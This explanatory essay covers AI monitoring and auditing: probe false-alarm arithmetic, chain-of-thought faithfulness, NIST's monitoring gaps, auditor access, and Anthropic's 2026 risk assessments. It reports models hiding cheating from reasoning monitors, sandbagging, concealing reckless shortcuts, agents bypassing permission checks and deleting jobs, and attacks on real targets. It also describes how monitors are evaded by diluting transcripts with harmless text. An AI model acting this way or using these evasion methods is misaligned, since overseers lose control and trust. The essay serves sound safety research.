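Training on long prompts worked, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. Kramár and colleagues preferred a probe that needed only short prompts for training. It averages over every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest average. Averaging reduces the effect of a single stray token, and using the highest average prevents a long harmless text from masking a harmful passage.

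Other differences between the training data and real use remain. The preferred probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation and 42% of those from automated red teaming, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21%. Google has since deployed probes informed by this work in public versions of Gemini. The long prompts in the tests were synthetic, so these percentages are better evidence of how probes fail than of how often they fail for Gemini's users.

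### A thousand false alerts for each true one

Even a far more accurate monitor would produce mostly false alerts, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, and that a monitor catches 99% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Ten million conversations then give

true alerts: 100 × 0.99 = 99

false alerts: 9,999,900 × 0.01 = 99,999

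That is about 1,010 false alerts for each true one, so only about 0.1% of alerts are correct. Catching every harmful conversation would lower the ratio only to 1,000 to 1, while reducing the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would lower it to about 10 to 1.

When setting their probes' thresholds, Kramár and colleagues counted one extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. Their preferred probe still flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 0.3%. If one prompt in 100,000 were an attack, the probe would raise about 770 false alerts for each true one, and Gemini about 330.

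The usual answer is staged review, in which a monitor that uses little compute checks everything, one that uses more checks what the first has flagged, and people read what is left. Suppose a language model rereads the 100,098 flagged conversations and keeps 95% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones. People then read 94 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones. At five minutes each, this takes about 91 hours, compared with more than 8,300 hours for all the original alerts.

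Kramár and colleagues tested a version with two thresholds, which accepts the probe's classification when the score is very low or very high and sends inputs with scores in between to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, it made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide.

The 1% in the example is optimistic, because the conversations that reach the second stage are the ones most easily mistaken for harmful. Flash wrongly flagged 14% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. At that rate, people would have to read about 14,000 false alerts, or 150 for each true one.

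Each stage also misses some harmful conversations. In this example, out of every 100, the first stage misses one and the second discards five more. The developer would struggle to find the one missed by the first stage by checking a random sample, because only one in about 9.9 million unflagged conversations is harmful. Published catch rates therefore come mostly from test sets and are subject to the same problems that long prompts caused for Gemini's probes.

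How many false alerts a developer can tolerate depends on how it responds to them. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if an alarm only makes the model try again. Suspending a customer's account requires much better evidence.

### What the chain of thought leaves out

A monitor that reads the chain of thought can miss anything the model doesn't write down. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. When the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

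*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks, even without artificially planted hints. One sign of this is that a model argues for the same answer to two questions that require opposite answers. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, but not completely faithful.

Korbak and colleagues explain why such results matter less for some dangers than for others. A model may write down its reasoning because the task requires it or only because it tends to. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of sequential steps before it writes the next token. If a task needs more steps, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. A model can follow a hint without writing anything, so the experiment by Chen and colleagues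 measures only the tendency to write reasoning down.

The low percentages therefore show that innocent-looking reasoning is weak evidence of innocent behaviour on easy tasks, but not that a model could plan a long and complicated act of sabotage without writing any of it down. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) cites one study in which models struggled to evade monitors on tasks that required written reasoning, and another in which some models could hide a side task when the researchers put enough pressure on them.

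The argument from necessity is also limited, because it establishes only that some of the reasoning appears in the text. The incriminating part may be missing, and a person may not be able to understand what is written. Korbak and colleagues also doubt that every serious harm requires much reasoning, especially once people routinely trust agents with important work. For example, an agent with access to the bank's database could delete all of it with one short command.

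Models often state their intentions openly. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" while exploiting a flaw in a task, and others that wrote that they were transferring money because a website had instructed them to. A monitor that catches such cases is useful as long as people don't treat a lack of alerts as proof of safety.

### Training that hides the evidence

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to solve programming tasks and gave it less reward when a second model found signs of cheating in its chain of thought. A small amount of this training made the model behave better. With more of it, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing this in its reasoning.

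Suppose a model in training gets a reward of 1 for a solution that passes the tests and a penalty of 0.8 for reasoning that mentions cheating. If honest attempts pass 40% of the time, they earn 0.4 on average, which is more than the 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 earned by cheating openly. But cheating without mentioning it earns 1, so a model that does this even occasionally will learn to do it more often.

Later experiments found similar effects from weaker pressures. According to *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, penalising particular words led a model to encode its reasoning. Other models, trained only on documents that described a monitor, learned to leave their misbehaviour out of their reasoning.

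Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, therefore want developers to preserve readable reasoning. They ask developers to measure how well monitors can use a model's chain of thought, publish the results and consider them before training or releasing a model. If the chain of thought becomes harder to monitor during training, for instance, a developer might return to an earlier version of the model.

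Avoiding penalties on the reasoning is not enough to protect it. Rewarding a model only for good-looking answers can also change its reasoning, because the same weights produce both. A penalty for length can make a model skip steps that a monitor needs. Some new designs let a model reason at length in its activations and might not need written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues also hesitate to recommend showing the chain of thought to users, since embarrassing passages would tempt companies to train the reasoning to look safe.

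They think a developer could reasonably choose to train the chain of thought if this made a model much safer and only slightly harder to monitor, so they do not ask for an absolute ban. However, the developer may be relying on the same monitor to judge whether the model has become safer.

The outlook for monitoring has worsened since 2025. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how much models can work out without writing anything down, and how well they can control what they write. Better initial training and some design changes improved models' ability to reason without writing, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase their control over what they write. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but expects larger and more capable models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning.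 *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports, based on the UK AI Security Institute's tests of new models, that many of the properties monitors rely on are weakening, some faster than expected.

Developers may be able to resist this trend. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that helps a reader predict their behaviour, and monitorability improved, even in models where it had already declined. Nobody yet knows whether the gains survive further training or a model's attempts at evasion. Developers also have to find out why monitoring failed before choosing a remedy. The reasoning may omit the relevant information, state it in a form nobody can follow, or state it clearly to a monitor that still reaches the wrong conclusion. A better monitor can fix the third problem and perhaps the second, but it can't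 recover information the model never wrote down.

Customers and regulators can't easily tell which of these is happening. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers publish an indicator for each of five conditions that chain-of-thought monitoring needs. The conditions form a chain, so when several indicators get worse at once, the one earliest in the chain shows where monitoring first failed.

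### What NIST found missing

Most monitoring of deployed AI has nothing to do with hidden intentions. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, surveyed the whole field for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published the work in March as NIST AI 800-4. They collected comments from three workshops held in 2025 and passages from 87 papers, and sorted them into six categories:

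| Category | Question | Main gaps and barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Few reliable right answers to compare outputs with; drift is hard to detect |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Logs lie scattered across many machines; some costs are hidden |
| Human factors | Is the system clear to people and of high quality? | Little knowledge of who the users are, what they want and how the system changes their behaviour |
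| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Deceptive behaviour is hard to detect |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Little tracking of broken terms of service; laws are complex and keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Few measures of benefit; incident reports miss harms spread over many people |

Incident logs can miss small losses spread across many people, which makes the total easy to underestimate. If a bank's chatbot gives 10,000 customers advice that costs each of them $20, they lose $200,000 in total, but each loss may be too small for anyone to notice and complain. The incident log would then be empty, and only a study comparing these customers with others would find the loss.

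Some problems affect every category. Organisations lack trusted standards for monitoring, and one workshop participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Companies have little incentive to report their own incidents. A business that builds on another company's model can't see inside it, while the developer often doesn't know how the business uses the model. Monitoring also needs money and scarce experts, and the logs it depends on may contain private information.

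The gaps that Rao and colleagues identified are useful as a list of work to do, but the number in each category is a poor measure of risk, because they recorded what practitioners consider difficult and did not measure which failures do the most harm. Security has a short list partly because they placed the problems of reporting attacks and flaws among those common to all six categories. They also finished their reading in June 2025, before most of the evidence appeared that models' reasoning is becoming harder to monitor.

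One participant asked how monitoring differs from an audit, and Rao and colleagues left the question open. An operator can monitor its own system, but an audit, as Verma and colleagues use the term, has to be independent. The value of an audit therefore depends on what the outside auditor can examine.

### What outsiders need to examine

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors who can only query a model lack much of what they need for an audit. With white-box access, an auditor can use the model's gradients to search for attacks, study its activations, and train it further. Further training matters for testing safeguards because a model may refuse every dangerous request in a black-box test but stop refusing after a little extra training, which anyone could do if the weights leaked.

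Casper and colleagues also want "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, documents and the developer's own test results. In Anthropic's auditing game, the only team that failed could only chat with the model. Auditors who know what the developer has already tested can also spend their time testing other things.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) agrees that stronger access is sometimes necessary, but defends black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit. Black-box access works with every kind of model, lets an auditor test situations that haven't occurred yet, and puts the developer's secrets at less risk. It also provides evidence about the system itself, whereas documents only describe it.

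Black-box results are not guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice, although the same work claims they are. That claim was too strong even for an ordinary program with changing inputs, and it is clearly wrong for language models that recognise tests or adjust their answers to the user's identity. White-box access doesn't automatically solve the problem. On the hardest models in AuditBench, tools that read the internals hardly helped the auditing agent.

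*Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) reasonably recommends matching an auditor's access to the claim under audit. An auditor can check whether a lending chatbot quotes the right interest rate just by asking it many questions, but needs the model's weights to check whether its safeguards survive further training. If the bank rents the model from another company, the auditor may need access from both the bank and that company.

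### Evaluators inside the developer

Amodei proposed much deeper access for outside evaluators in September 2026, when he called on AI companies to slow improvements to their models. Outsiders would need a way to check that a slowdown was real. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Amodei suggested placing evaluators inside the companies. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish what they found.

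Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that the idea was "extremely naive". He argued that documents alone are of little use, because an auditor with a million of them can do no more than an auditor with none. Auditors mainly need access to people. But evaluators who work beside the staff and go drinking with them on Fridays may come to think of them as friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

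The two demands conflict because the conversations that teach evaluators most about a company also create the friendships. Companies could replace the evaluators regularly, but each new group would need time to learn how the company works. It would help more if somebody other than the company paid the evaluators and decided whether to renew their contracts.

The other main objection concerns redaction. Anthropic would keep the right to remove information that was proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive. Amodei ruled out removing a finding merely because it was unfavourable, but Edwards expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial. Some secrecy is justified, because a published description of a weakness could help attackers. But readers can't judge the reason for a redaction without seeing what was removed, so an independent person would have to read the full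 findings and confirm that each removal was necessary.

Auditors also disagree about how to use their access. Chiodo wants to sample a model's behaviour when it hasn't detected that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples don't reveal new problems before they happen. His objection holds for rare harms, because a random sample, like a replay, will probably contain no cases of them. Chiodo's method is better for common faults because it avoids the distortions of an invented test.

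Embedded evaluators can also examine the monitors. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write that monitors built from developers' own models are now the main oversight of agents working inside those companies. They want evaluators to check claims including that the monitors cover every internal use, that they would detect an agent acting against the company's wishes, and that they can be trusted, since a monitor made from the same model as the agent may share its faults. Apollo Research, where Hobbhahn works, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. Apollo stands to gain if companies adopt such evaluations, but its claims are specific enough for another auditor to test.

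### Promises and laws on audits

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments, so breaking one is not in itself illegal. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the American companies Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know the minimum against which those controls should be judged.

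In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. Developers will find a legal duty harder to abandon than a promise, but their systems change much more often than once a year, so an audit can become outdated before the next one.

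### Why an audit ages

An audit examines a particular combination of model, instructions, tools and safeguards. Suppose an auditor runs the bank's agent through 2,000 realistic clean-up tasks in March, and it never deletes a live application. With 95% confidence, the rate of such mistakes on similar tasks is below ln(20) / 2,000, or about 0.15%.

In April the bank adds an instruction telling the agent to finish the day's queue by five o'clock, and the agent may now skip a check it always made in March. In May the bank gives it a tool for merging duplicate customer records, so the agent could now lose an application in a way that none of the 2,000 tasks could have revealed. In June the supplier replaces the model. The 0.15% limit is still correct for the March system, which the bank no longer runs.

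A monitor that worked well with one model can also stop working when a new model replaces it. A probe's weights are fitted to one model's activations, and the same activations can represent something different in the next model. The developer therefore has to retrain the probe and repeat the tests for long prompts and false alarms. A monitor that reads the chain of thought will still run after the change, but it may miss more if the new model writes down less of its reasoning.

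The audit can become outdated even if the bank changes nothing, because customers may start to use the agent differently, which is a form of drift. Participants in NIST's workshops asked whether to retest on a schedule or after particular events, and Rao and colleagues report no agreed answer. When the bank itself changes the system, it is better to retest after the change than on a schedule. If the bank records which parts of the system each finding depends on, it can repeat only the affected tests. After adding the merging tool, for example, it would retest how the agent handles customer records, but not its tone in letters. The bank also needs regular checks for drift, because no single event marks its start.

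Annual audits alone are too slow for the leading models. Anthropic released three versions of Claude Fable between June and November 2026, so an auditor who spent the summer on the first would have published findings about a model the company had already replaced.

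## How the four tools depend on one another, in the release decisions of 2026

Outside auditors struggle to keep pace with new models, so developers make most release decisions on their own evidence. Anthropic has published its reasoning for one of them. In Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated April, the company assessed whether Claude Mythos Preview might do harm on its own initiative inside the organisation that uses it, for example by spoiling safety research, planting weaknesses in code or copying its own weights to an outside server. It concluded that the risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models". (Anthropic withheld the model from general release for a different reason, mainly its skill at cyberattacks, and Anthropic notes that its safety policy did not require this.)

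### Would it try, and would it succeed?

To cause this kind of harm, a model has to attempt something harmful, and the attempt has to succeed. Anthropic assesses the two separately. As a sum,

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

If the chance of an attempt is 1% and a fifth of attempts would get past the safeguards, the risk is 0.2%. Anthropic rates both parts in words and gives no such numbers. Its main claims fit together as follows:

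| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Weakness Anthropic admits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training did not teach dangerous goals | Review of training tasks, monitoring of training | Such goals would leave visible traces | Some faulty tasks got through, and some kinds of fault leave no trace |
| The model has no dangerous goals | Simulated audits, interpretability, trial use by staff | It could not hide a goal in all of these settings | Behaviour with a rare trigger may never have appeared |
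| It is bad at hiding things | Tests with secret tasks | It tried its best | It may have failed on purpose |
| Monitors would catch most attempts | Red teaming, planted incidents | It does not know the monitors' gaps | Some attacks get past nearly every time |

The third claim supports both the second and the fourth. Anthropic saw no signs of a hidden goal, which could mean that there is none, that the model hid it, or that no test brought it out. To judge how well the model can hide things, Anthropic gave it secret side tasks to complete during ordinary work. In one set of these tests, called SHADE-Arena, the model completed the side task undetected about 3.8% of the time when it reasoned at length, compared with about 0% for earlier models. It also could not reliably keep a password secret through a long conversation.

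A model that gives away a password would probably give away a dangerous goal too, unless it was failing the test on purpose. Mythos Preview can probably tell that it is being tested, and a model with something to hide would have a reason to fail. Anthropic thinks deliberate failure is unlikely, partly because scores on the secret-keeping tasks have risen plausibly from one model to the next. But it was surprised that Mythos Preview kept the password less well than Claude Opus 4.6, and in a separate test the model once submitted a worse answer than it could have, to look less suspicious.

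Anthropic found one real fault in Mythos Preview, which sometimes ignored instructions and took reckless measures to finish a task when it met an obstacle. It lied about this or tried to conceal it in fewer than two outputs in a million. That rate comes from Anthropic's monitors, so it leaves out any concealment they missed.

Anthropic also gives reasons for thinking each route to harm is unlikely, and rates every reason "weak" or "moderate". The "very low" conclusion therefore depends on several of these reasons not failing together.

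### From "very low" to "low"

In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the same danger "very low but not negligible" for Opus 4.6. In June the rating for Mythos 5 was still "very low", although the summary of its system card mistakenly gave it as "low" until Anthropic corrected it. In August Anthropic raised the rating to "low", attributing the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

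A blog analysis, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes the most serious of these. In late July, the UK AI Security Institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models, giving them internet access and removing their normal safeguards. In ten runs, the models took unsanctioned actions against real targets. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* says that models in one of Anthropic's own evaluations also had unintended internet access 141,006 times and broke into real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI led it to review its records.

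Anthropic thought its formal arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating as a precaution. This was right, because a surprise after an argument has concluded that something is very unlikely may mean that the argument relied on an untested assumption. The August assessment also covered "Model 2", an internal model that appears to be more powerful than Mythos and that Anthropic does not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). An unreleased model still needs this kind of assessment, because most of the routes to harm start inside the company.

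### Where each tool needs another

A simulated audit cannot show by itself whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test. Anthropic therefore used interpretability methods to suppress Mythos Preview's internal representations of being tested, then ran audits again. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions and misuse, but its levels of deception and power-seeking changed little. These results are reassuring if the suppression worked, but they might have looked the same if the model could still recognise the tests in some other way.

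Interpretability needs behavioural tests to settle such doubts. Researchers can train a model to misbehave only when it does not recognise that it is being tested, suppress that recognition during a test, and see whether the misbehaviour appears. Anthropic cites published research supporting the method but acknowledges that nobody has shown it works in Anthropic's own setting. The company also did not use suppression in its most realistic audits. Readings of a model's internals also need outside confirmation. For example, the natural language autoencoder's texts about Russian answers became convincing when researchers found the faulty training examples.

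Monitors need robustness testing because most of them are models that an attacker can fool. Anthropic's main monitors for Mythos Preview were versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that read transcripts of the newer model's work. Without planted incidents, the company could not know how many real ones they missed. The monitor that reads both prompts and replies gave these results:

| Planted material | Share flagged |
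|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous behaviour | 100% |
| Secret side tasks, with the model's reasoning visible | 97% |
| A set of hard cases | 87% |
| The same cases after a long harmless transcript | 63% |
| The same cases with long harmless passages before and after | 32% |
| The best strategy a human attacker found | about 0% |

Anthropic considers the 32% test less realistic, because its real monitor checks a long transcript many times. The human attacker worked for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and spent three weeks on the test. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview is unlikely to use the strategy because the model does not know about it, and admits that its monitoring relies significantly on "security by obscurity". This is a reasonable bet for one model, but a poor one for later models that might learn of the weakness from their training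 data. Anthropic left the details out of the public document partly for that reason.

Planted incidents also test only for the kinds of failure that somebody thought to plant. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. The monitor flagged both incidents, but they never reached a researcher, probably because a later filter concentrates on the most dangerous plots. Anthropic had tested that filter by inserting five transcripts from a red-teaming exercise into a day's traffic, and the filter forwarded four of them, but five staged attacks are weak evidence of how it handles accidents.

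Simulations, in turn, need records of real use. Before giving staff wide access to an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review, its first such review, and the model passed. The model's most worrying behaviour then appeared when staff used it in their work. Anthropic later wrote that it had not been aware of the level of risk when it first deployed the model internally. Some of Anthropic's simulated audits now give the model real tools on isolated computers, with copies of the company's code and sessions from actual users.

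Monitoring and simulation depend on each other. Testers use the real incidents that monitors detect to make simulations realistic, and they use simulated incidents to find what monitors miss. If a monitor misses a certain kind of incident, testers may never learn to simulate it, and so may never discover the gap. Someone then has to notice the damage itself, or an outside tester has to look for problems that nobody at the company has seen.

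### Keeping checks out of training

A developer who finds a fault will want to train it away. Suppose a model has 50 bad habits and an audit can detect 45 of them. If the developer trains the model until the audit finds nothing, five remain. The model is better than before, but repeating the audit is now useless because it cannot detect the remaining habits. The outcome is worse if the model learns to hide a habit instead of dropping it, as OpenAI's model did when training penalised its reasoning.

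An audit can lose value even if nobody trains on it directly. Suppose a flawed model has a 10% chance of passing, and the developer tests ten versions without fixing the flaw. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A reader who hears only about the version that passed will think the evidence is much stronger than it is.

Anthropic tries to prevent this by keeping its audits and monitors, its tests of fixes, and its training data separate. It does not train against the audits and monitors or use them to try out fixes. When one of them reveals a subtle problem, staff build a small, separate test that reproduces it, try their fixes on that test, and take the training data for the fix from a third source. For example, when Claude was refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research, staff traced the refusals to stylistic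 features of the prompts and corrected an imbalance in other training data, without adding any examples of safety research. If Claude then refuses fewer safety research requests too, it has probably learned something more general than how to pass the test.

Anthropic followed the same rule after early problems with Mythos Preview. It added training tasks that penalise destructive shortcuts, but made them unlike its evaluations. The tasks gave no reward for finishing the job, so the model had nothing to gain by taking a shortcut and hiding it. Anthropic has not corrected some other faults, including a tendency to report wrongdoing, because it had not studied their causes closely enough to fix them in this way.

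One experiment shows why the separation matters. Anthropic had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of cheating to make the cheating harder for the training monitor to detect. After one attempt, the monitor still flagged every transcript often enough to meet Anthropic's threshold for a severe problem. When the model could make up to 50 attempts and read the monitor's reasoning between them, about 40% of the cheats fell below that threshold. Training against a monitor would give a model far more than 50 attempts.

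The separation has already failed once, when a technical error let the programs that assign rewards read the model's chain of thought in about 8% of its reinforcement-learning episodes. Some of these programs may have rewarded reasoning that looked good, and Anthropic does not know how much this affected the model. The error could have made the model better at keeping secrets, which would weaken the claim that supports much of the risk argument. However, the same error affected Opus 4.6, so it probably does not fully explain why Mythos Preview did better on the secret side tasks.

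Even if a technical barrier kept all test data out of training, the staff who design the training would still know roughly what the audits will measure, and thezvi argues that they are therefore likely to optimize for those measures. A review by Claude in the August report raised a similar concern. Only an evaluator whose tests the developer has never seen can remove this problem, and only until the developer sees the results and starts to act on them.

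### When every check misses the same thing

Suppose a dangerous model has to get past an interpretability check, an attack test, a simulated audit and a monitor, and each misses 10% of dangerous models. If the misses are independent, the chance that all four fail is

0.1⁴ = 0.0001, or 0.01%

Now suppose that half of each check's misses have one shared cause, such as the model's ability to tell when someone is watching. This cause is present in 5% of cases, and all four checks then fail together. In the other 95%, each check must miss 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5.3%, to keep its total at 10%. The chance that all four fail becomes

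0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053⁴ ≈ 0.05, or 5%

This is 500 times the figure for independent checks. Adding a fifth check with the same weakness, or even a hundred more, would hardly lower it. The developer has to remove the shared weakness or add a check that doesn't have it.

In the argument about Mythos Preview, an ability to hide would be such a cause. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model with a dangerous goal is good at hiding it. If the model is good at hiding, the audit and the monitors each miss it 90% of the time. Otherwise, each misses it 10% of the time. Each then misses 14% of such models. If their failures were independent, both would miss the model about 2% of the time (0.14 × 0.14), but the true figure is 5% (0.05 × 0.81 + 0.95 × 0.01). Anthropic acknowledges in its August report, as thezvi notes, that many of its other claims would fail if models had strong abilities to act covertly.

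The August report also describes shared failures with ordinary causes. For eleven months, Anthropic ran the traffic of its outside data workers, about 133 million exchanges, without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. A later review of stored transcripts found no worrying misuse. In another case, an employee's agent started further agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many computing jobs. Neither the logs nor the monitors covered these agents, so staff discovered them only because of the deletion. Without a monitoring record, Anthropic cannot confirm that the deletion was a mistake.

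Anthropic also argues that a model willing to attack would probably do so more than once, giving the monitors several chances to catch it. Even if a model set its attack rate to maximise the chance of attacking exactly once over many opportunities, it would attack either never or at least twice about 63% of the time. But that figure includes the cases with no attack, and when such a model does attack, it attacks only once about 58% of the time. Anthropic's better argument is that Mythos Preview was poor at controlling how often it did something rare. Repeated attacks also help the monitors less if they all exploit the same gap, since a monitor that misses the method once may miss it every time.

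### Models that make the same mistakes

Shared errors matter more as AI models take over the checking. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a job-applicant screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question had four options and models chose among the wrong ones at random, they would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design shared more errors. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies, so buying a monitor from a competitor only partly solves the problem.

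Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, allowed for the fact that two accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Their measure has the form

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In a simplified version, two models that each get 90% of four-option questions right would agree on about 81.3% of the questions if their errors were independent. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity is (0.900 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. They also found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes.

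Most of this evidence comes from test questions, and a model that makes the same chemistry mistakes as another may still detect that the other is sabotaging a program. The finding about judges is more relevant here, because Anthropic uses Claude models to grade, monitor and score other Claude models. The company found no sign of deliberate collusion when it looked for it. Researchers also spent tens of hours reading transcripts, a substantial minority of them chosen by random sampling or other methods that did not depend on a model's scores, and found few important problems that the models had missed. Anthropic also tested whether a model monitoring a copy of itself would overlook bad behaviour, but Opus 4.6 did most of the grading, so the grading could have the same weakness the test was meant to detect.

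Human reading is the better check, though it works best for common errors that a person can recognise. Two models can miss the same thing without colluding if both learned from similar data that a certain kind of code looks harmless.

### Choosing checks that fail for different reasons

Defenders of layered safety accept that no set of checks is fully independent. They aim for checks that fail for different reasons, so that whatever defeats one is less likely to defeat the next. Anthropic's jailbreak filters, which combine a probe with a separate classifier, are a small example.

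Anthropic's audits provide a more direct example. Its researchers trained a model to insert flaws into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. The alignment audit missed this behaviour because it never reproduced those conditions. Monitoring, which only had to recognise bad code when it appeared, detected the behaviour, and the tools that check training data flagged the examples used to teach it. This supports the case for layering these tools, but the evidence comes from a single model, which the researchers had not trained to conceal what it was doing.

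Some of the most useful safeguards work without judging what a model is thinking. Limits on how fast data can leave the network make stealing a model's weights slower and easier to notice, whether the thief is a person or an AI. A second employee has to approve access to the weights. Processors for running AI models are so valuable that staff may notice if something uses them without permission. Anthropic rates several of these safeguards as weak on their own, and a very capable model might get around them. A model that had learned to write innocent-looking reasoning could defeat an audit and a monitor together, but that alone would not defeat these safeguards.

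Developers can measure how often their checks miss the same flaws. Suppose a team plants 200 flaws and two checks each miss 20. If the misses were independent, both checks would miss about two flaws. If half of each check's misses had a shared cause, both would miss 10 or 11. The result would apply only to the kinds of flaw the team had planted, but it would show whether a second check was worth adding. By April 2026 Anthropic had tested its audits in four exercises with deliberately misaligned models, which is far too few to measure overlap this way.
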